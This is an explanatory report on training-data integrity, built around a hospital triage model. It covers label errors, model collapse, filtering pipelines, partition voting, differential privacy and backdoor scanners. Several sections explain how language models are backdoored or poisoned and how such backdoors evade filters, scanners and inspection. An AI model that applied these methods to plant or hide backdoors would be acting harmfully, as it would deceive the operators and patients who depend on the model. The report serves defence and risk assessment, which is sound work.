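An organisation can estimate this risk in steps:

> P(tampering) = P(intrusion) × P(write access, given an intrusion) × P(alteration, given write access)

If a hospital has an illustrative 20% chance of an intrusion, a 50% chance that the intrusion includes write access, and a 5% chance that an intruder with write access alters training data, the combined chance is 0.5%. The 5% is close to a guess, since most known intruders seem to want data or money. The hospital has a better basis for estimating the chance of write access, because it can look up which accounts have it. If it makes nine in ten of those accounts read-only, and an intruder is equally likely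 to steal any of them, the chance of write access falls from 50% to 5% and the combined chance from 0.5% to 0.05%, while the chance of data theft stays the same.

### Who owns each route

The table applies these distinctions to the hospital. The categories are plain descriptions, and general catalogues would divide them among their privacy and security headings.

| Event | What the hospital loses | Category | Natural owner | First task |
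|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder copies records from cloud storage | Confidentiality | Data theft | Security team | Revoke access and establish what left |
| Thief copies records from the labelling contractor | Confidentiality | Supply chain | Manager of the contract | Find out what the contractor held |
| Chatbot reveals a patient's address | Confidentiality | Privacy leak through a model | Privacy office, with the model's developers | Restrict the chatbot and test for further leaks |
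| Intruder overwrites labels or weights | Integrity, and usually confidentiality | Data or model poisoning | Team that maintains the model | Stop training and compare files with trusted copies |

The owner should be someone who can carry out the first task. A security team can revoke a password but probably can't retrain a chatbot. A privacy office may hear from the patient first, but it needs the developers to find out whether the address came from the model's weights or from a document library.

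One intrusion can need two entries in a risk register. OWASP lists a leak of training data and the poisoning of stored data as separate threats, but recommends some of the same protections for both, such as keeping sensitive data in restricted areas. For poisoning, it also recommends checking the quality of the data, which would not prevent theft. The hospital could therefore give the shared protections a single owner and still need someone else to inspect the labels.

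Separate entries also help staff decide when an incident is over. In the Microsoft case, revoking the token ended the outside access within two days of the report. Staff could then close an entry about theft once they had also replaced the passwords. An entry about tampering should stay open until they have verified the model files, including those that users downloaded during the three years before the token was revoked.

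## What counts as an integrity failure when nobody attacks?

Staff who check the hospital's files after an intrusion will probably find errors that no intruder made. Labellers misread records, imports scramble columns and processors occasionally miscalculate. These can all be integrity failures, although NIST's attack taxonomy excludes them. They are also better documented than attacks. Researchers have counted the wrong labels in well-known datasets, but nobody has confirmed that an attacker changed a production model by poisoning its training data.

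### Wrong labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) has the most thorough count of label errors, covering the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm compared each label with the predictions of a model that hadn't trained on that example, and flagged the labels that looked wrong. Five paid online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged only a sample. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong.

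| Test set | Contents | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.12% |

The average error rate over all ten datasets was 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had passed. But some of these "errors" are ambiguous. Of the 2,916 in ImageNet, most workers agreed on the algorithm's alternative label in only 1,428 cases. In another 597, they thought both labels applied.

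A wrong label in a test set doesn't change the model, but it can affect which model a developer chooses. Correcting the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 didn't change how models ranked against each other. But when Northcutt and colleagues increased the proportion of mislabelled examples in ImageNet by 6%, the small network ResNet-18 did better on the corrected labels than the larger ResNet-50. Larger networks are better at learning the labellers' typical mistakes, which raises their score if the test contains the same mistakes. An organisation whose data has more labelling errors than ImageNet could therefore pick the wrong model.

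### Faults between the source and the model

A record that was correct when written can be wrong by the time the model reads it. Suppose the hospital takes over a clinic that records body weight in pounds, and nobody converts the figures to kilograms. The clinic's patients then appear 2.2 times as heavy as they are. An 80-pound child appears to weigh 80 kilograms, so a dose that is dangerous for the child looks normal.

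Joins, which combine two tables by matching their records, can go wrong less visibly. If the software matches a patient table to a prescription table by row number and one table has lost a row, every later patient is paired with somebody else's prescription. Each column still has about the right average and range, so checks on single columns miss the error.

Duplicated records give some cases too much weight. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that they can make a model fit its training examples too closely to do well on new ones, and that near-duplicates, which differ in formatting or abbreviations, are harder to find. Missing records give the cases they leave out too little weight. In one Indian conservation project, patrollers disputed a model's predictions of where poachers would strike, and the developers then learned that most of the poaching attacks had never been in their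 data.

The poaching case comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). The researchers interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries, working in areas such as health, farming and road safety. They were looking for "data cascades", in which an early data problem causes further problems downstream. 92% of practitioners reported at least one, and 45.3% reported two or more. The most common trigger, reported by 54.7%, was moving models from clean training data to a messy physical world. Poor documentation affected 20.8%, and teams mostly discovered it by chance while reviewing records by hand.

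The 92% is the share of people who remembered a cascade, not the share of projects or years with one, and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks. An organisation therefore can't use it as a likelihood in a risk register. It does suggest that anyone who has built several such systems has probably seen one go wrong because of its data.

### Hardware that miscalculates

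Silent data corruption happens when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists ageing components, manufacturing defects and radiation among the causes. Such errors can get past error-correcting codes, the extra bits that computers use to detect and repair damaged data. The error enters during the calculation, so the training files stay correct and their hashes still match, but the error ends up in the model's weights.

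*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that wrong results were generally infrequent, but that some values were off by large factors. The size of the immediate disturbance is a poor guide to the eventual damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) compared the largest change a fault caused in the loss with the change remaining at the end of training. Faults in the calculations that determine which words a language model attends to caused smaller changes than faults in several other parts of the model, but the effects lasted longer.

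Hardware faults are mainly a problem for companies that train on tens of thousands of processors for months, since more hardware means more chances of one. Even for them, the severity is uncertain. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes the cumulative effect of permanent defects on the finished model as largely unexplored.

### Training on model-generated text

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe what they call model collapse, another way for a model to lose accuracy without an attacker. If each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, the models first lose rare cases and eventually produce output that hardly resembles the original data.

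Chance alone can cause an integrity failure. Suppose a model that has learned its data perfectly generates a training set for its successor, and a certain fact appears in that set c times on average. The chance that the fact is missing is about e⁻ᶜ, which is 37% if c is 1 and 0.7% if c is 5. A successor trained only on that set can't recover a missing fact. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. A drug mentioned ten times would therefore disappear about a hundred times sooner than one mentioned a thousand times.

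Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on text generated by the previous version. Performance declined when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it.

The main objection is that developers don't normally throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive small language models on children's stories. The error rose when they replaced the earlier data with each generation's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data. They explain the difference with a simple linear model. If data is replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, the i-th generation's contribution is proportional to 1/i², so the total stays below 1.65 times the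 first generation's contribution. For a model that generates images of faces, the error still rose when data accumulated, but much more slowly than when it was replaced.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this, but both results can be true because the two teams define collapse differently. In a regression setting, where the model predicts a number, Dohmatob's team found that making as little as 1% of the training data synthetic can stop larger training sets from improving the model. They count that as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team requires the error to grow without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. They argue that ordinary practice can avoid the most catastrophic versions, but that the loss of rare data is a real threat. Schaeffer also co-wrote the 2024 reply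 by Gerstgrasser's team, so the two papers aren't independent.

Later research has focused more on when collapse happens. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if the model that wrote the text learned only from stable sources. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats a sufficient share of real data as critical.

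*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages and corrects for the known errors of the AI detectors used. The share was 11.6% on the most connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. If obscure facts are mostly on obscure sites, the text that matters most for rare cases is being diluted fastest. But the estimate doesn't measure the share of AI text in training data, because developers filter what they collect, and a page that somebody corrected with a chatbot may be accurate.

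A hospital could create a purer version of the problem by itself. Generated text would gradually replace the original records if doctors drafted their notes with a chatbot, the hospital retrained the chatbot on those notes, and a retention policy deleted everything older than two years. The notes would also lack authenticity if the system recorded the doctor as their only author.

### When errors cancel out and when they don't

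The five planted readings in the earlier averaging example moved the mean because they all pointed the same way. Suppose instead that k of n readings are wrong by an amount s, and each is equally likely to be too high or too low. The typical shift in the mean is then:

> random errors: s√k / n
>
> errors in one direction: sk / n

If 500 of 10,000 readings are wrong by 40, errors in random directions typically shift the mean by about 0.09, while errors all in the same direction shift it by 2. Collecting a hundred times as much data at the same 5% error rate reduces the first shift to about 0.009 but leaves the second at 2, so more data helps only with random errors.

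Similarly, wrong labels do more damage when they are concentrated. If a tired labeller gets a random 1% of the hospital's labels wrong, about 99% of each drug's labels are still correct, and the model can learn the right answer for each drug. If the same number of wrong labels all concern one drug that accounts for 1% of prescriptions, the model learns the wrong answer for that drug. An attacker can do even more damage by designing individual examples, as Biggio and colleagues did with their planted digit.

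Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, tested how well language models tolerate random error by training GPT-2-sized models on eight billion tokens of web text with sequences of random tokens added. Even when 20% of the dataset was noise, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. By contrast, Souly and colleagues created a backdoor with just 250 gibberish documents. The results differ partly because the teams measured different things, since a model with a backdoor can also have a normal loss on clean text. But the trigger also gave the planted documents a consistent pattern for the model to learn, which pure noise lacks.

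Noise with some pattern may be more harmful. When Ru and colleagues drew the noise from a narrow part of the vocabulary, average accuracy on four classification tasks fell from 71.2% to 69.8%, even though the loss on clean text was lower than with ordinary noise. Accuracy didn't fall with a different classifier on top of the same model, so this is weak evidence.

Random errors don't always cancel out. If a broken join gives a random 20% of patients somebody else's dose, a straight-line fit of dose against weight will be about 20% too shallow, however many patients the hospital adds. Errors are also less likely to average out in small samples, so a drug with only four records can end up with mostly wrong labels by chance.

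Accidents are often systematic too. A missed unit conversion affects every record from one clinic in the same direction, and a labeller who misunderstands a guideline makes the same mistake each time. Northcutt and colleagues describe the label errors they found as primarily systematic, because people confuse things that look alike. An accident can also produce something like a backdoor. If a faulty export marks all of one clinic's prescriptions as safe, the model may learn that the clinic's code means "safe". The effect on a patient may be the same as an attack's.

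### Is drift an integrity failure?

Suppose a new guideline halves the safe dose of a drug. A hospital's old prescriptions still accurately record what doctors prescribed, but a model trained on them now approves dangerous doses. The joint government guidance treats such drift as a data-security risk, alongside poisoning.

Drift can be called an integrity failure because the definition covers the accuracy of the model as well as the data, and the model has become less accurate. But the records haven't changed, there is no correct earlier version to restore, and the remedy is to collect new data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre itself calls degradation from drift "natural and expected". If every outdated model counts as an integrity failure, nearly every deployed model will eventually have one, and the term stops being useful.

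A better test is whether the data still matches what it is supposed to describe. A table of prescriptions from 2019 to 2023 stays accurate, but a table of current maximum doses becomes inaccurate on the day the guideline changes, even if nobody touches it. By this test, much of what people call drift is an ordinary integrity failure. Sambasivan and colleagues use "hardware drift" for cases such as a traffic camera moved by the weather, or a drop of oil on an image that a model could mistake for cancer. Those records are wrong from the moment the equipment makes them. The same is true of records from a feed after it switches from miles to kilometres without a change of label. Their "human drift" includes changes in people's responses to COVID-19 between the first day of the pandemic and the hundredth. That is better described as a failure to maintain the model, because the records were right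 but the model's assumptions were out of date.

### Mistake or malice?

An investigator might find that one contractor wrongly labelled 200 prescriptions for the same drug "safe". The contractor may have been bribed or may have misread the guideline. The concentration on one drug is weaker evidence of bribery than it seems, because honest errors also cluster.

If 1 in 100 such discoveries is malicious and this pattern is 20 times as likely under malice as under error, seeing the pattern raises the odds of malice from 1:99 to 20:99, or a probability of about 17%. The investigator should take that seriously, but an innocent mistake is still far more likely. Both inputs are guesses, and nobody has good data on how often such discoveries are malicious.

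The speed of the change doesn't reveal intent either, since a patient attacker can mislabel three records a week. Comparing the bad records with others that the same person or program handled is more useful. If the contractor made the same mistake on every drug that the guideline covers, a misreading is more likely. If the errors began with a software update and affect every labeller, the update is probably the cause. But an attacker who knows this can imitate a common mistake, and clean-label poisoning leaves no wrong labels to find.

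Such comparisons depend on records of who changed what and when. Some of the cascades that Sambasivan and colleagues heard about took two to three years to appear. By then the contractor may have left and the logs may have expired, so the investigator may have to record the cause as unknown.

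## How well can poisoning and tampering be prevented or detected?

The first control in the pipeline is a log of who changed which data. An organisation can then filter the data, train in a way that limits the influence of a few records, scan the finished model for backdoors, and try to remove any it finds by further training.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A hash shows whether a file has changed, and a digital signature also shows who vouches for it. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

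The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends both, along with provenance records. Under its guidance, an organisation signs its original data, and anyone who revises the data signs the revision. Before each training run, staff check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they abort the run and audit the whole database.

These checks should catch an intruder who overwrites labels in storage, unless the intruder has also stolen a signing key. But they can't catch anything that was already wrong when the record began. A contractor who labels dangerous prescriptions as safe can sign the labels with a valid key, and the labels will pass every later check. So will body weights that a clinic recorded in the wrong unit. The Centre acknowledges a similar limit for content credentials, which are signed metadata that show a media file's origin and edits but don't establish whether its content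 is true.

Once someone discovers the fraud, the hospital can still use the records to find every label the contractor signed and exclude those labels when it retrains. Without signatures, it might have to relabel everything.

Crawled web pages have no trusted original, so the Centre suggests a consensus approach, such as using an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose any genuine material that appears on only one.

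A developer could also block files whose hashes match known poison, but this would fail against a service that generates new text for every visitor. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the protest project that feeds faulty text and code to crawlers, and found that 98.0% were unique.

### Filtering web data

Language model developers run crawled data through a curation pipeline, a series of rules and classifiers that remove duplicates, unwanted languages and low-quality pages. Zhang and colleagues tested whether public pipelines also remove poison. Three of the researchers checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain by hand and found defects in 68.0% of them, including code with its logic reversed and a news report about a nonexistent baseball team.

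The table shows how much text survived three pipelines.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Web text already curated for FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM-baseline removed nearly all the poison, but also nearly all the good text. The poison survived the other two pipelines more often than ordinary web pages did, partly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. Most of the poison that the pipelines removed failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter. Poison Fountain's text resembles technical documentation, and the same rule removes genuine documentation even more often, so the pipelines were filtering the text by its format rather than its errors.

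The results for code were worse. The StarCoder2 pipeline for source code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Among the code files the researchers had checked by hand, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards.

The study also found such material in public sources of training data. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's feed in the first half of 2026. The released FineWeb dataset contains one page from Nepenthes, a tool built mainly to waste crawlers' time with endless linked pages of generated nonsense. One page among hundreds of millions is unlikely to affect a model. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on the material. They also tested only public pipelines, so a company's private filters may do better.

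Checking whether a document is true would address the weakness more directly, but it is hard to automate. The researchers gave six language models the same instructions as the human reviewers. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92 on a similar scale.

### Looking for outliers

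Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets, so developers can examine each item more closely. Outlier detection flags items that are unlike the rest, so it works well if the poisoned items look unusual. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a filter for recordings of spoken commands removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings in most scenarios, and never more than 8% of the clean ones.

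Detection works poorly when the poison looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three outlier detectors and a language-model judge on fine-tuning data that was about 2% poison. The poisoned examples were normal-looking, on-topic questions and answers, and most configurations found none of them.

Filters can also do well against one attack and badly against another. *TraceGuard* (2026) compared several filters on 19 poisoned image-and-text datasets. The filter it proposes caught at least 90% of the poison in every dataset, while three others averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. Developers tend to report favourable results for their own filter, but the others' poor averages are a good reason to ask which attacks a product has been tested against.

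The percentage of poison removed can be misleading, because the damage may depend on how many poisoned items remain. In the speech study, removing 99.0% of the poison left 54 recordings, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate jump. If a share s of poisoned items passes a filter, an attacker who needs m of them in the training set has to submit m/s. In the experiments on simple backdoors, 250 documents were enough, so an attacker would have to submit about 270 at StarCoder2's pass rate and 2,500 against a filter that catches 90%. These figures are only illustrative, since those filters faced different documents, but the attack would still be possible against a filter that catches 90% of the poison.

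False alarms also matter. The largest model in those experiments trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents. A filter that caught 225 of the 250 poisoned documents but wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would also flag about 1.5 million clean documents. That is too many to read, but the developer could discard everything the filter flagged. At the same error rate, a hospital with 12,000 records would get only about 120 false alarms, which a pharmacist could check by hand.

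Published tests of filters often leave out the false-positive rate at the threshold the filter would actually use. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of filters for documents that a chatbot retrieves, and 12 didn't report this rate. The survey doesn't cover filters for training data, but a buyer of either kind would need the same information.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

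*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that limits the effect of poisoned data without trying to find it. The method splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and returns the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part based on the item's own content, so adding one poisoned item affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

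This makes it possible to prove how much poison a particular answer can withstand:

> number withstood = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the runner-up. The formula divides by two because each poisoned item can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up.

Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 that a prescription is dangerous. Thirteen poisoned items could at worst make the vote 25 to 25, so the answer withstands 13 items if ties go to "dangerous" and 12 if they go to "safe". Altering an existing item counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different model's part of the training data. Under either tie rule, the answer therefore withstands only six altered items.

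The hospital can apply the formula to data that may already be poisoned. A 38 to 12 vote then proves that the answer would have been the same without any 12 of the items, though the answer could still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee covers accidents as well, but a unit error affecting a thousand records would exceed almost any margin.

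To withstand 250 poisoned items, the winner would need a lead of 500 votes, or 501 if ties go to the runner-up. That requires at least 500 models, so each learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). "Poison withstood" is the number of insertions or deletions that at least half of the test images can withstand and still be classified correctly.

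| Dataset | Models | Average images per model | Poison withstood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | None | 44.52% |

Models can learn to recognize digits from 20 examples, so splitting the data among many models reduces accuracy only slightly. Photographs require more examples. Beyond a certain point, adding models weakens the guarantee against poisoning, because models trained on too little data are often wrong and rarely agree by a wide margin.

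The method does much better if the attacker can change only labels. In a variant for this case, every model learns general features from all the unlabelled images but sees labels only for its own part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the variant was 89.02% accurate overall, and its predictions for at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. The variant suits the hospital's case well because the contractor changes only labels. If the contractor mislabelled 200 prescriptions, the winning prediction would need a lead of at least 400 votes, and 500 models trained on the hospital's 12,000 records would get 24 labels each. Whether 24 labels are enough would depend on how much the models could learn from the unlabelled records.

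This approach is a poor fit for large language models. If 500 models split the 260 billion tokens in the earlier example evenly, each would get 520 million, while even the smallest models in that study trained on 12 billion. It is also unclear how the models would vote on a paragraph of free text.

The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If so, partition voting is as good as any defence can be, up to a constant factor, as long as its models learn efficiently. The conjecture also implies that extra clean data helps a defender who splits it up, even though it did little to protect ordinarily trained models in the 250-document experiments.

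### Differential privacy

Organisations mainly use differential privacy to make membership inference harder, but its limit on the influence of any single record also applies to a poisoned one. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes S:

> P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

S could be all the models that approve a certain dangerous prescription. If ε is 0.1, one poisoned record can raise the probability of getting such a model by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. For a second poisoned record the same limit applies again, so the factors multiply. For k poisoned records the limit is:

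> P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kε) × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The table shows this limit when the probability on clean data is 1%.

| Poisoned records | Highest possible probability, ε = 0.1 | Highest possible probability, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.6% | No limit |
| 10 | 2.7% | No limit |
| 40 | 54.6% | No limit |
| 250 | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives more than 100%, so it rules nothing out, though the attack might still fail. For the contractor's 200 labels and an ε of 0.1, the factor is e^20, or nearly 500 million. A smaller ε would extend the guarantee to more records but need more noise, which lowers accuracy. Practical versions often allow a small extra probability, δ, which weakens the guarantee further as k grows.

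Experiments are consistent with the formula. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) attacked two standard types of private training and found that they resisted a small number of poisoned items but were vulnerable to a large enough number.

### Scanning the finished model

An organisation that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, but it can inspect the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. The scanner prompts the model with formatting tokens from its chat template. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the model may respond with parts of those examples, including the trigger.

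The scanner collects this output, picks out suspicious phrases and scores them on three signs of a trigger:

- The model's attention concentrates on the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt.
- The model's output becomes much less random.
- Incomplete or garbled versions of the phrase still work. In some models a single token of the trigger is enough.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models. That is a small sample of clean models, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. In another test, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models backdoored to write insecure code.

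Microsoft recommends the scanner only as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a hospital that uses a commercial chatbot over the internet can't run it. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. Backdoors with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct than those with fixed outputs, and a real attacker might well prefer the varied kind.

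Other scanners search for a trigger directly. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a search for a phrase that makes a model give the same response to unrelated prompts. The model's suspicion score is the share of prompts on which the phrase works. One attack in the report's tests needs two phrases, one in the operator's instructions and one in the user's message, so a search for a single phrase could easily miss it.

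A scan may also find phrases close to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger contains the word "deployment". Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an auditor would have a lead but not proof.

Operators can also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers reading the internal activations of deliberately backdoored models detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. The classifiers needed no examples of the trigger, so such monitoring could stop a harmful action even if operators never identify the trigger, though the result comes from controlled experiments.

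### Retraining on clean data

If the hospital knows which records are bad, it can remove them and train a new model from scratch. If it doesn't, it can continue training the existing model on data it trusts and hope the backdoor fades.

Further training varies widely in how well it removes backdoors. Clean fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoor in Llama, but the one in the largest agent still worked about half the time after a full round of clean post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning doesn't dependably clean a model. It cites a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to resist. The method removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

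Developers can measure whether retraining has removed a backdoor only if they have its trigger. Without it, developers who see no bad behaviour after retraining may have removed the backdoor or may never have activated it. It therefore makes sense for them to scan for triggers first, and to test any they find both before and after retraining.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two ways to construct such backdoors. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the requested amount.

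The first backdoor works on any model and uses a digital signature. The company adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes the output if it does. Only the company has the key needed to produce a valid signature. Someone who can query the model but doesn't have the key can't feasibly find an input on which its output differs from that of the version without the backdoor. Someone who can read the model's code might notice the extra component, so this backdoor is hidden only from outside testers. It also survives further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters.

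The second hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The researchers prove this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random features, but not for large language models.

Both results depend on assumptions:

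- **The attacker trains the model.** An outsider who can only add data doesn't control the model's code or its random numbers.
- **Certain mathematical problems are hard.** The first construction needs secure digital signatures, which much of the internet already relies on. The second needs more specialised assumptions about problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.
- **The inspector has limited computing power.** An inspector with unlimited time could find the backdoor.

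Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through data poisoning would usually be detectable in this sense, because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces. They also suggest defences that don't require detection. A customer could demand proof that the company trained the model and chose the random numbers correctly. The customer could also add noise to every input to disrupt the trigger, but this works only if they know roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

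Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that when a backdoor enters only through the labels of poisoned data, an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is too complex for the defender to learn. To plant the backdoor, the attacker's training has to turn labelled examples into a model that recognises the trigger. A defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too.

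Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave the expected results. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models recognised it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16, neither did better than guessing.

The weakness for a real defender is that someone must first supply examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried getting them from an existing trigger-search tool. The tool's examples worked about as well as true ones when the trigger had one or two phrases, but when it had ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The proof also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key.

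The hospital's position therefore depends on whom it distrusts. A contractor who can only mislabel data can't plant a cryptographically protected backdoor, but a company that trains the whole model might.

### What the joint guidance recommends

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend most of the controls that act before or during training. The table lists their main recommendations against poisoning alongside the evidence for them.

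| Recommended control | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Strong for later changes, since they rest on established cryptography; none for data that was wrong from the start |
| Random or delayed snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia | The guidance cites the study that showed the weakness, but no test of the remedy |
| Anomaly detection and data sanitisation | No test results cited; independent measurements range from almost no poison found to over 98% |
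| Several models that reach a consensus | No test results cited; a proof exists if each model trains on separate data |
| More clean training data | A reference to OWASP; experiments on language models contradict it for simple backdoors |
| Certification by suppliers of data and models | None cited |

The agencies' advice on consensus asks for "distinct" models but omits an important condition, that the models train on separate data. The agencies reason that poison may affect only some of the models, but it can affect all of them if they train on the same dataset.

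The advice to outnumber poisoned data with clean data, so that the model "forgets" the poison, is also partly out of date. Adding clean data may still help against plain falsehoods, but the 250-document experiments, published after the guidance, give reason to doubt that it works against backdoors.

The guidance calls for adversarial testing and, where possible, formal verification of finished models, but it doesn't mention backdoor scanners. The guidance appeared in May 2025, nine months before Microsoft described its scanner.

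The agencies acknowledge that filtering at the scale of the web is "a best-effort endeavor", and they want suppliers to provide test results for their filters if they can. They also recommend that suppliers certify that their data contains no known compromised material. Customers would learn more from the test results, because a supplier that has never looked for compromised material could truthfully sign the certification.

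## What belongs in a register entry for these risks?

After choosing its controls, an organisation still has to record the risks. In the European Union, two laws affect what it records: the AI Act, which sets requirements for certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. Neither law gives a likelihood for poisoning or theft, so the organisation has to estimate that itself.

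Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a language model on notes from past emergencies to sort emergency patients into "urgent" and "can wait". Each month the hospital sends 1,000 notes to an outside contractor, whose staff label them, so after a year it has 12,000 labelled notes.

### What the AI Act requires of training data

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs outside safety approval under a law listed in Annex I, such as the EU's medical device law. The triage model could therefore fall under both annexes.

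These requirements don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A hospital whose model falls under both should plan for the earlier date.

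A system already in use on its compliance date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A system intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The hospital would need legal advice on whether it counts as a public authority and whether retraining the model on new notes counts as a significant design change.

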